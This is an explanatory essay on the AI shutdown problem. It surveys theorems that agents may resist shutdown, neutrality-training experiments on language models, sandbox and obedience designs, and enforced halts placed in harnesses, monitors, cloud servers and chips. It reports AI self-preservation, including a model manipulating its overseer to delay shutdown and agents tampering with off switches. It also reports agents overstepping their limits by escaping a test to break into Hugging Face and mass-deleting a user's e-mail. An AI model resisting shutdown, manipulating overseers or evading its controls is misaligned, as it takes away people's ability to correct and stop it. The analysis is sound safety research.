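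Designers could make an agent impatient by rewarding early results more than late ones. But an agent with no patience would consider only its next action, and Thornley expects it would appear to flail wildly. An agent with any more patience will sometimes accept a loss in order to tamper, so people have to keep the actual loss from tampering larger than the loss it would accept.

Another option is to drop the sixth assumption and train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley thinks this can be only part of a solution. Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent penalized for blocking the button could still use other tricks. Thornley adds that training against each trick, such as building a decoy button, might teach the agent specific aversions instead of a general one, and that nobody understands these systems well enough to tell the difference. The aversion might also be strong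 enough to prevent tampering in training but too weak when the agent has much more to gain. This argument is about what designers can be sure of, and it includes no estimate of how often a trained aversion would fail.

### Having no preference about when to stop

The second and third theorems both assume completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to violate it by giving them "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent. The agent would have no preference between lives of different lengths, and would choose between them at random. Thornley compares this to a customer who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes mint with chips over plain mint. No scoring of the flavours can reproduce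 that pattern, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would have to score higher than plain mint.

Thornley argues that an agent like this won't simply decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between lives of definite length. Whatever it does, it gives some probability to shutdown at each possible time, and resisting only shifts those probabilities. Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. For example, if a shop spins a wheel to choose a customer's free ice cream, a customer with no favourite flavour won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. On this assumption, the agent won't give anything up to make a longer life more likely, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

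Thornley illustrates it with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can resist shutdown at the cost of one paperclip:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if shutdown comes early | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips if shutdown comes late | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better in both rows, and allows it. The proposal's main attraction is that the agent allows shutdown even though its goal is one nobody would want it to have. Designers need only instil a lack of preference about length, which Thornley expects to be much simpler than instilling human values.

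One objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could make trades that leave it worse off. It might swap mint with chips for pistachio and then pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than mint with chips. An agent that foresaw this might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan and stick to it. An engineer only needs this to be possible, even if some philosophers consider it irrational.

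More importantly, the guarantee holds only where resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. If resisting also brought in more paperclips in both rows of the table, the neutral agent would resist.

### Training for neutrality

The training method has an agent play the same level many times without any memory of its earlier attempts. The reward for collecting a coin of value c is

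λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where i is the number of the current attempt, a is how many earlier attempts had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most that the agent could collect in an attempt of this length, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose that there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the first two attempts were both long. A long third attempt then earns 0.9 times the basic reward c/m, and a short one earns about 1.11 times. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices. Its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as it can. Dividing by m stops a longer attempt from paying more just because it offers more coins.

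Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried this on simple agents in small grid mazes. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 new ones. Each maze had a button that delayed shutdown, so a run could be short or long. On a scale where 1 means choosing the two lengths equally often, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two training algorithms. They also scored 11 and 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents trained in the ordinary way. Usefulness here means the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

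A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a more direct test on the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained both models on multiple-choice questions about runs of definite length, then gave them 500 questions of a new kind. In the new questions, a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at each length. This trade always raised the expected score, so a model that maximised its expected score would make it every time.

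| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Questions where paying was the likeliest answer | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Training on one kind of question clearly changed the answers to another. But a neutral agent would never pay, and the trained Qwen model would still do so about three times in ten if it sampled its answers. The Llama model also became reluctant to delay shutdown when delaying would have improved its score at every length, so part of what it learned seems to be to leave the shutdown time alone. That mistake may be fairly safe, but it isn't the preference the theory describes. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model influenced a human overseer to gain more time in 91 per cent of cases before training and 47 per cent after. The models made all these choices in written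 scenarios, not while running as agents with tools.

In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal concedes that neutrality alone guarantees nothing about subagents. A neutral agent would build other agents if doing so looked worthwhile no matter how long it ran before shutdown. Exact copies would also be neutral, and the original wouldn't give up anything to hide its actions in order to delay shutdown. This limits the problem, because people would probably notice if they were watching.

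### Putting the stop command first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) keeps the agent's preferences about shutdown but makes them depend on the human's command. If the human orders a shutdown, the agent prefers shutting down to staying on; otherwise it prefers staying on.

The simplest way to do this is to add a bonus for obeying. If a task is worth at most 10 and the bonus is 15, an agent with one task obeys. But an agent with three tasks, worth up to 30 together, can gain by evading shutdown. The bonus therefore has to grow with the number of tasks, which has no limit. Nayebi's weights would have the same problem if the work kept growing, because they depend on a fixed bound on the task's value. An infinite bonus doesn't help either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent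 could no longer tell good work from bad.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore give each option two scores, one for obeying the stop command and one for the task. The agent compares the obedience scores first and uses the task scores only to choose between equally obedient options. This means no task score can outweigh the command, but the agent can still tell good work from bad.

Designers would probably have to build in the first score by hand. An agent that learned it from examples of human preferences could get it wrong. If the examples did not record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, for instance, the agent would learn whichever choice was more common. Building in the score suits an agent with an explicit utility function, but it is unclear how to do this in a language model, whose behaviour comes from training.

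The model also starts after the human has decided whether to order a shutdown, so it does not cover an agent that talks its operator out of giving the order. The model therefore omits much of what Thornley means by not preventing a press of the shutdown button.

Strict priority also works badly under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that an agent with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive at all, since every drive carries some risk of a death. They think a stop command mostly avoids this problem because its meaning is clear. In their model, though, the agent chooses whether to comply. If its actions instead affected the probability that it would comply later, it would sacrifice any amount of work for the smallest increase in that probability.

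An agent that obeys a stop command whatever the consequences also needs something else to handle them. When a pilot switches off the autopilot, the pilot takes over the flying. Benavoli and colleagues guarantee that their agent will stop, but not that stopping will be safe. They accept that where no qualified person is present, the surrounding infrastructure has to bring the system to a safe state.

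### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer gives the shutdown-seeking agent a second goal, doing useful work, and designs its surroundings so that its attempts to shut down do no harm. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak and has a shutdown button just outside it, while the outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. An agent too weak to leave the inner sandbox can only pursue its second goal, but one capable enough to be dangerous should be able to get out and press the button.

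The hard part is matching each dangerous ability to a way out of the inner sandbox. If the worry is that the agent might gain unrestricted access to the web, its builders can set up a public web page that triggers shutdown when anyone visits it, and tell the agent the address. If the worry is manipulation, they can offer puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person. An ability that nobody anticipated might have no matching way out.

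The second goal addresses a standard complaint about shutdown-seeking agents, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes as fairly safe but not very useful. But the agent may waste effort looking for a way out, although Conitzer expects that designers could make it optimal to give up after a short while. People might also come to depend on an agent that one day finds a way out and switches itself off.

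A more serious worry is that after a shutdown, the agent's owners could strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent, then do the same each time it escaped, until it was capable enough to escape the outer sandbox too. Conitzer's informal proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous agent this way assumes that people stop making stronger systems after the first such shutdown. It also assumes that every dangerous ability has a matching exit, that developers test a weaker system that can reach the exit before they build a dangerous one, and that this weaker system presses the button at once. Conitzer offers the proof mainly to show how much has to be true for the design to work.

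### The difference a request makes

All three proposals respond to the danger that a useful agent will tamper with its off switch. David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the theorems do not establish this danger in the cases that matter most. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it prefers to eat it, but if he tells the dog to drop it, the dog prefers to drop it. The first preference is unconditional, while the second is conditional on the request. Thornley's first theorem describes unconditional preferences, because nobody in it has asked the agent to do anything.

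Thorstad adds an earlier step in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request can change the agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous. Suppose carrying on is worth 5 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to disaster, and the agent puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent. Carrying on is then worth about 4, so the agent continues. If an urgent request raises its estimate to 2 per cent, carrying on is worth about −15, and the agent has reason to shut down. This is the reasoning behind the off-switch game. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes may not want to tamper with the button after someone has asked it to stop. That breaks Thornley's sixth assumption, so the theorem no longer applies.

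Thorstad also separates resisting shutdown in general from resisting it when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. Arguments that AI threatens humanity need the second kind of resistance. An agent might ignore an order to stop a harmless task but still give way when people warn it of a disaster, since most agents will have several goals and a catastrophe would set back many of them. Thornley argues that designers may fail to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that such an agent is still far from one so indifferent to people that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and does not think experiments so far have closed this gap.

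A separate theorem has a similar weakness. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. They assume it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits the training. If one of these functions favours shutdown, its reward for shutting down can be swapped with its reward for some other unfamiliar state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function fits the training equally well, but it favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. With nine such states, at most one function in ten favours shutdown.

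Thorstad objects that training does shape behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, even if it has never come across one before. This seems right about today's language models, and it removes most of the reason to treat the theorem as a prediction. The objection is less effective against Thornley's doubts about trained aversions, because Thornley accepts that training might teach a general lesson and doubts only that anyone can check whether it has.

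Thornley's 2025 paper also partly answers the larger objection. It presents neutrality as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to make agents that do what people want and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown. It gives several reasons why both attempts might fail: the rewards may be wrong, an agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and it may start to work against its trainers partway through training. None of this shows that failure is likely. Thorstad is right that an argument for existential risk needs evidence that it is, but a designer can want a safeguard against a failure without thinking it likely.

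The appeal to requests also has a gap, because it covers only what an agent does after someone has asked. A dog that always drops things when told to has a reason to eat them out of earshot. Similarly, an agent that merely prefers to obey orders may do better by making sure nobody gives any, whereas one that cares about what people want has reason to make sure it hears their objections. Thorstad's own version of the problem requires that agents not try to prevent requests, but the model in which the request comes first does not test this.

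Thorstad's argument is also of limited use to ordinary users because it focuses on catastrophe. Yue wanted to save her e-mail, and an agent that accepts being stopped only when the stakes are enormous could have deleted all of it.

### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad also objects that the usefulness measure does not account for the performance an agent loses by choosing a short run. In one of the mazes from Cullen and colleagues, an agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the time it has, or press the delay button and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button every time and gets 4. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and average 201. Both agents would get the maximum usefulness score.

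Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they end up in jail, they will be better off not having paid their taxes. This person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar example, in which a driver reasons that paying for protection is pointless because the money is wasted whether or not someone smashes the windscreen. The driver is wrong because they would rather pay and have an intact windscreen than not pay and have a smashed one. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference for a longer life, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

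That defends the agent's consistency, but its owner still gets fewer coins. Thornley's better defence is that agents in the real world would not choose at random how long to run. They would take the chances of shutdown as given and work as well as they could within them. Their owners would then mainly lose the benefits of actions that are worthwhile only because they keep the agent running. If a breakdown counts as a shutdown, for example, a neutral warehouse robot would not spend a minute avoiding one. People could do some of that work themselves. Whether neutrality is worth the lost benefits and the extra human work depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, and the theorems don't give that probability.

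### Consequences for enforcement

The theorems show that agents with certain preferences will tamper with a shutdown button if they can. They do not show that every useful agent has those preferences, or that any existing agent does. In the 2024 paper, Thornley looked for an assumption that designers could clearly train a useful agent to violate in a way that would keep it safe to shut down, and did not find one. This limits what people can currently promise about an agent, but the lack of a guarantee is not evidence of resistance, and the agent may well stop when told.

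Anyone who has to run an agent without that promise has a reason to want a stop that does not depend on it. The first theorem applies only if the agent's actions can change the probability that the shutdown button will be pressed. If they cannot, even an agent that strongly prefers to stay on has no reason to tamper. MuZero cannot change that probability, and an enforced stop is an attempt to make the same true of more capable agents.

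The proposals for willing agents also depend on things outside them. Benavoli and colleagues' proposal requires infrastructure that can reach a safe state, and Conitzer's requires an outer sandbox that holds for long enough. Thornley's neutral agent requires the least. As with Holtman's agent, a modest barrier can be enough, provided that resistance has some downside for the agent and gains it only time.

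## The case for a halt the agent cannot refuse

People can support enforced stops without thinking agents are hostile. If an agent obeyed 99 out of 100 stop orders, its owner would still want another way to stop it, because nobody could tell in advance which order it would ignore.

### Five steps

Perez gives a recent version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. An instruction to stop reaches the model as text, and the model weighs it along with everything else in its context.
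2. The weight it gets varies, and nobody can yet certify that a particular model will comply.
3. The model's output has effects only through software that carries it out, and people control that software.
4. Those people can halt the software, or something beneath it, whatever the model outputs.
5. Anyone who needs a dependable stop should therefore place it in that software or below it.

A language model receives even a sterner instruction as text, so whether the agent stops still depends on how the model responds. In OpenClaw, a message that says only "stop" avoids this problem only because the harness intercepts it before it reaches the model.

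The second step contains two claims. In experiments that Perez cites, compliance varied between models and with the placement of the instruction. The claim about certification matters more. Even a perfect test record would leave some doubt, because models often suspect they are being tested and may behave differently when they are not. Ordinary software is easier to check. A program that rejects every request once somebody has set a flag does so in a drill just as in an emergency, so its owner can learn a good deal by trying it.

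An agent can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger, who had only changed their display name to match the owner's. An agent that judges orders by their text will sometimes obey the wrong person, whereas a halt in the harness can require a password.

The third step concerns the harness's permissions rather than the model's attitude, because text about resisting shutdown does nothing until the harness executes it. But whether people control the harness depends on the installation. Yue's agent could run commands on the same computer that ran its harness. If an agent has permission to change its own harness, the harness is no longer outside the agent's control, and the halt has to be enforced at a lower layer of the system.

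Researchers who favour corrigibility mostly dispute step four. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a robot that can disable its off switch, and Soares and colleagues doubt that builders can foresee every way past a barrier. Nayebi's proofs challenge step two because they would let designers certify an agent's compliance, though they don't yet cover long tasks. Thorstad doubts that agents would resist, but the argument requires only that nobody can guarantee they won't. Perez accepts all five steps but thinks they leave out the people and institutions that would have to use the halt.

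The argument is weakest between steps four and five. Even if a request to stop is unreliable, an enforced halt may be unreliable too, so each halt needs its own evidence. The argument also doesn't establish that an enforced halt leaves the system in a safe state. It supports having an enforced halt available, but not necessarily using it before a request.

### The reference monitor

Computer-security engineers faced a related problem half a century ago, when they had to run unverified programs on machines that held other people's secrets. James P. Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program, and allows only what the rules permit. Anderson set three conditions: the system must invoke the monitor every time, programs must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small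 enough to analyse and test completely.

In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed the first condition as a design principle called *complete mediation*, under which the system checks every access to every object. Their list also included *fail-safe defaults*, under which the system refuses any action that is not explicitly permitted.

The equivalent for an agent is a gateway that every request with an outside effect must pass through. To stop the agent, a person changes one setting, and the gateway then refuses every request. The gateway checks only the request it has just received, without having to infer what the agent is trying to do, so Nayebi's impossibility result, which concerns predicting an agent's behaviour, doesn't apply to it.

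Each of Anderson's conditions rules out some tempting designs. To be invoked every time, the gateway has to be on every route from the agent to the outside. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, the gateway has to be in the operating system or the network, since a check on the mail tool covers only mail. To be tamper-proof, the gateway has to run under an account, and preferably on a machine, that the agent cannot change. Industrial safety systems show why this matters. Perez recounts that in 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware written to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state.

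The size condition excludes the model, because nobody can check its billions of numerical weights one by one, and it probably excludes most harnesses too. The two camps come closest to agreeing on this condition, since Carey also wanted a shutdown module simple enough to verify.

Halting is the easiest job such a monitor could have, because it only has to refuse every request. Deciding what to allow while the agent is working is much harder. A monitor that checks each request separately can't distinguish deleting one old e-mail, which may be fine, from deleting several hundred in a row, which may be a disaster. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a monitor that also tracks what has happened so far. If an agent has read confidential material, for example, the monitor can block it from sending anything outside for the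 rest of the session.

Tallam, who works at the software company Kamiwaza, extends complete mediation from single requests to the agent's whole loop. The monitor can step in at seven points, from the forming of a plan to the writing of the audit record. It can allow or deny an action, and it also has six other responses:

- pause the agent;
- escalate to a person;
- narrow the agent's permissions;
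- modify the action;
- defer it until some condition holds;
- roll back an action that has already taken effect.

The design also limits the authority that one agent can pass to another. An agent can do only what everyone in the chain of delegation, including itself, has unexpired permission to do. For example, if a user who may read, archive and delete lets an agent read and archive, and that agent lets a helper read, the helper can only read, whatever it asks for. Because permissions expire, authority also ends unless someone renews it.

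In Tallam's reference implementation, the monitor reached each decision in less than ten microseconds. An agent that deletes two e-mails a second has 500,000 microseconds between deletions, so the check would barely slow it. But Tallam tested only the core of the policy engine, without a live agent, and argues for the design's safety properties without formally proving them. The design is also in tension with Anderson's third condition, because a monitor that judges plans, tracks sessions and edits requests has much more code to verify than one that can only refuse. One remedy is to keep the halt in a separate, smaller component, so that a fault in the more complex rules cannot disable it.

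Tallam's design fails closed, meaning that an action goes ahead only if every relevant control confirms it. A broken monitor therefore stops the agent instead of letting it act unmonitored. This is the right default for an agent managing a mailbox, but if an agent is balancing an electricity grid, suddenly blocking all its actions could itself be dangerous.

### Official support

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, adopted much of this reasoning in the summer of 2026. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to unsanctioned actions that AI models under evaluation had taken on the open internet by calling for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. He warned that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough.

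On 20 August the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that build or run agents. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. The NCSC also advises running every agent in a robust sandbox that controls what it can communicate with on the local machine and over the network.

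Accounts of the NCSC's advice differ on how far to trust the model's own safeguards. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, summarises it as a warning not to rely on them. In Professional Security's milder account, organisations should first understand those safeguards, then add others where a failure would do more harm than they can tolerate. The milder version is easier to defend because an agent that drafts replies for a person to send may not need a separate halt, while one that can empty a mailbox does.

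The NCSC also asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose its controls. That decision affects how the agent can be stopped. An agent that needs approval for each action stops if the person does nothing, but somebody has to intervene to stop an agent that acts alone, and the halt has to work when nobody may be paying attention.

An international meeting on AI safety that Singapore organised in May 2026 reached a similar position. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including Summer Yue, set out principles for managing agents. The eighth is that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must be unable to tamper with these controls. The contributors want developers to build the controls as system-level privileges, outside the agent's reasoning loop. They also hold whoever controls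 the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary.

These bodies recommend a halt the agent cannot refuse, but their agreement is not evidence that existing products have one. The principle also leaves open where in a system the halt should go.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where people can halt a running agent. The list is not in order of use, and Perez notes that it is incomplete. The holders in the table come from Perez, as do most of the entries for what survives a halt. The timings are rough orders of magnitude, and the one for chips is for a design that nobody has built yet.

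| Site | Who usually holds it | How soon a halt acts | What survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | About a second | Tool requests already issued |
| Tool interfaces | Organisation running the agent | When the service next checks the credential | The agent's other tools |
| Server running the harness | Organisation running the agent, or its cloud operator | Seconds | The model, which other programs can still call |
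| Servers running the model | Model provider | Minutes to hours | The harness and the requests it has already sent |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Hours to days | Work on all other chips |
| Power supply | Data centre or utility | At once, at the breaker | Effects on outside systems, though perhaps not the logs |

Stopping the model from generating output prevents new requests for action. A provider can do this by refusing further calls from a customer's account, and the harness can do it by cancelling the call in progress. Both methods are quick because a model produces its output piece by piece and can stop between pieces. However, if the model has already output requests for 50 deletions, the harness may still perform all of them.

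**Tool interfaces.** An agent uses a credential to access a mailbox or a database, and revoking the credential blocks that access. This is often the most precise halt available, because it removes one ability and leaves everything else running. If Yue's mail service let her revoke the agent's access from a phone, she might not have had to run to her Mac mini, because the next deletion would have failed even if the agent kept trying.

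How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the service checks credentials. Some services look them up on every request, so revocation is immediate. Others accept a credential until it expires without checking again. If a credential lasts an hour, an agent deleting two messages a second could delete up to 7,200 after its owner revokes the credential, compared with 600 if it lasts five minutes. Short lifetimes therefore limit the delay even when nobody can make the service check more often.

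Revocation also has fewer side effects when each agent has its own identity, which is another of the NCSC's recommendations in Heaton's summary. If an agent borrows an engineer's account, revoking the credential also locks out the engineer, so people may hesitate to do it.

The service an agent is accessing can also cut it off. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By Perez's account, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A halt like this needs no cooperation from the agent or its operator, but it protects only one target. Only someone who controls the harness or the model can end the run itself, and that person first has to learn that something is wrong. This is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice, reported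 by Professional Security, that operators should make their agents' traffic as easy as possible for others to recognise.

Perez treats cutting the network connection as one of the ordinary ways to stop the harness. Disconnecting the computer that runs it prevents new actions beyond that machine. If the model runs on a provider's servers, this also cuts the harness off from the model, so the loop soon has nothing left to execute. But a process already working on local files can continue, and people who manage the machine remotely can no longer send it an orderly shutdown command. A better arrangement blocks the agent's traffic at a firewall and leaves a separate management connection open.

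A halt can be applied at **the server running the harness**, as Yue did when she killed the processes on her Mac mini. In a company, the harness often runs on a rented virtual machine, a simulated computer that the cloud operator can switch off from outside. Many operators can also suspend the machine and keep the contents of its memory, which resembles a category 2 stop and preserves evidence of what the agent was doing. A halt at the server ends only one copy of the program. A person or an automatic supervisor can start it again elsewhere, and jobs it has passed to other computers may continue.

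In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that interrupting a group of agents requires reliable tracking of every process the agents have started or delegated. They are writing about future markets in which agents hire one another, but the point applies to any agent that can start a background task. Without this tracking, a person who stops the main program can't be sure that the work has stopped.

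A provider can halt a model for all users at the servers that run it. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July.

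This shows that a halt at this site is possible on short notice. But every agent that relied on those models lost them at once, whether or not it was doing anything wrong. Meanwhile, each harness kept running and could still complete the requests it had already sent. Refusing a single account's calls would be a far less disruptive response to one misbehaving agent. Withdrawal makes more sense when the fault lies in the model and could appear in any agent that uses it.

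Cutting the power at the equipment stops everything running on it. Cutting the power further away may take longer to work, because data centres keep batteries and generators in case the public supply fails. Perez warns that a sudden loss of power can destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

A halt at a lower site generally depends on fewer other systems working, but it also stops more. Revoking a credential stops only one agent's mail, provided the mail service refuses the credential. Cutting the power depends on almost nothing else, but it affects every customer whose work shares the equipment. People are likely to hesitate before using the broadest halts, which adds to the delay. An owner therefore has good reason to prefer the highest site that the agent cannot interfere with and to keep a lower one in reserve. These sites often belong to different firms, so one owner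 may not be able to use them all.

### Off switches in chips

Models run on specialised processors, and several proposals would build a halt into these chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection, so Petrie's chip works only while it keeps receiving permission. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch, after the handle that a train driver must keep holding to keep the brakes off.

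Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block goes through the following cycle:

1. It starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on.
2. It generates a large random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes the number to an authorising body.
3. If the body approves, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends the licence back.
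4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the block stops performing its share of the chip's work.

The last step is effective because every block also does work the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data, so the chip's results become useless when the blocks stop. The single-use number ties each licence to one request, so an old licence doesn't work again. Since the allowance starts at zero, switching a halted chip off and on does not end the halt, which is in the spirit of ISO 13850.

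The blocks would take up little room. Petrie estimates that each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. The design includes so many blocks for redundancy, because a chip that may be in hostile hands should not depend on one lock.

Petrie suggests that licences could last for days, so that people have time to repair a broken connection before it shuts down legitimate work. One of Petrie's calculations assumes two licences a day, in which case an authorising body that decided to halt a chip might have to wait up to 12 hours for the current licence to expire. In that time, an agent deleting two messages a second could delete 86,400, enough to empty many inboxes. Shorter licences would allow a faster halt but would make every chip more dependent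 on the authorising body and the connection to it.

Petrie's design is mainly meant to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more, after theft or diversion. It might also help if researchers found that a common way of building AI produced dangerous systems, and governments wanted to stop that work everywhere. Petrie does not offer it as a way to rescue an inbox, and it would be a poor one, partly because it cannot pick out one bad agent among the many that may share a chip. Petrie mentions licences that would cover only particular models or approved tasks, but leaves them to future work.

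Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes an alternative more like Anderson's monitor. A separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-resistant enclosure would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and check everything that goes in or out. Engineers could concentrate protection and testing on this one component, but it would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the chip down.

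A third proposal, from the research organisation RAND, would reduce a chip to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expired, though the chip would still run. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them. The comparison suggests that licensing a chip's functions is commercially workable, but it doesn't show that the lock would hold against a determined owner.

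Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Policy proposals often mention them together, but they are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | State in April 2026, according to Ansari |
|---|---|
| Suspending a customer's cloud account | In wide use |
| Export controls on advanced chips | In force |
| Secure start-up and signed reports on a chip's software | Present on the H100, for the security of cloud customers |
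| Chips that stop or slow down when a licence lapses | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that require several parties' cryptographic approval | Concept only, with no prototype |

Of these, only suspending an account can halt a running agent today, and it works only on rented equipment. Export controls restrict who can buy a chip but do not affect what the chip does afterwards. The H100's security features could become part of a licensing system, but they are currently meant to protect customers from one another and from the cloud operator.

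Ansari cites an estimate that chip-level halts would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began at the end of 2026, that would be between 2032 and 2034. Meanwhile, existing chips would go on running without the mechanism. Ansari adds that most hardware proposals focus on training, when developers create a model, whereas an agent does its damage when the model is in use. Petrie's blocks would stop both training and use because they don't distinguish between them.

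The strongest objection to remote disablement is that a few countries, above all the United States, dominate the supply of advanced chips, and other states will be reluctant to run hospitals or armies on hardware that a foreign government can turn off. Ansari points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for such schemes, works with the consent of its members and cannot disable a reactor remotely. Petrie leaves open who should issue the licences. One proposal would require all or most of a defined group of governments to agree, which would make abuse harder but could slow an urgent halt.

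### What delay costs

However reliable a halt is, the agent keeps working until the halt takes effect. Suppose that an agent is wrongly deleting two e-mails a second. Its owner takes 20 seconds to notice, 5 to decide and 35 to deliver the halt, perhaps by running to another room. The loss is the rate multiplied by the total delay:

2 × (20 + 5 + 35) = 120 deletions.

The halt in this example works perfectly and the owner still loses 120 messages. The sum also shows which improvements would help most:

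| Change | Delay in seconds | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 120 |
| A button that delivers the halt at once | 25 | 50 |
| Software that notices within a second, with the rest unchanged | 41 | 82 |
| Software that notices within a second and halts the agent itself | 1 | 2 |
| No faster halt, but a limit of one deletion every ten seconds | 60 | 6 |

The button improves the halt more than any other single change, since delivery took more than half of the minute. The speed limit saves even more messages, although it doesn't stop the agent. It reduces the number of messages lost during each second of human delay, and it works even while the owner is asleep. But it also slows legitimate work. Clearing 3,000 unwanted messages would take more than eight hours instead of 25 minutes, so an owner might apply the limit only to actions that are hard to reverse.

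The formula slightly understates the loss because it leaves out work the agent has already handed over. If the harness sends deletions to the mail service in batches of 50, a halt just after a batch has gone out may not save those 50 messages. Smaller batches reduce this loss, as does a waiting period between a request to delete and the deletion.

People can shorten the decision to stop an agent by settling it beforehand. In Professional Security's report, Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx says that someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". Noticing a problem is harder to speed up. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that earlier guidance from the NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster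 than people can review. If an agent makes 200 deletions a second and its owner takes 20 seconds to notice, it will have made 4,000 deletions by then.

At such speeds, the trigger probably has to be automatic. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving some automated overseers the authority to interrupt agents, because they can react faster than any person. They also suggest circuit breakers like those that suspend trading on a stock exchange. A mild alarm would slow particular agents, and a severe one would pause all nonessential activity. Either way, the system would pass the case to an analyst and resume full operation only after someone had established what happened. Perez notes a precedent in aviation, where certified flight-control systems can already override the crew.

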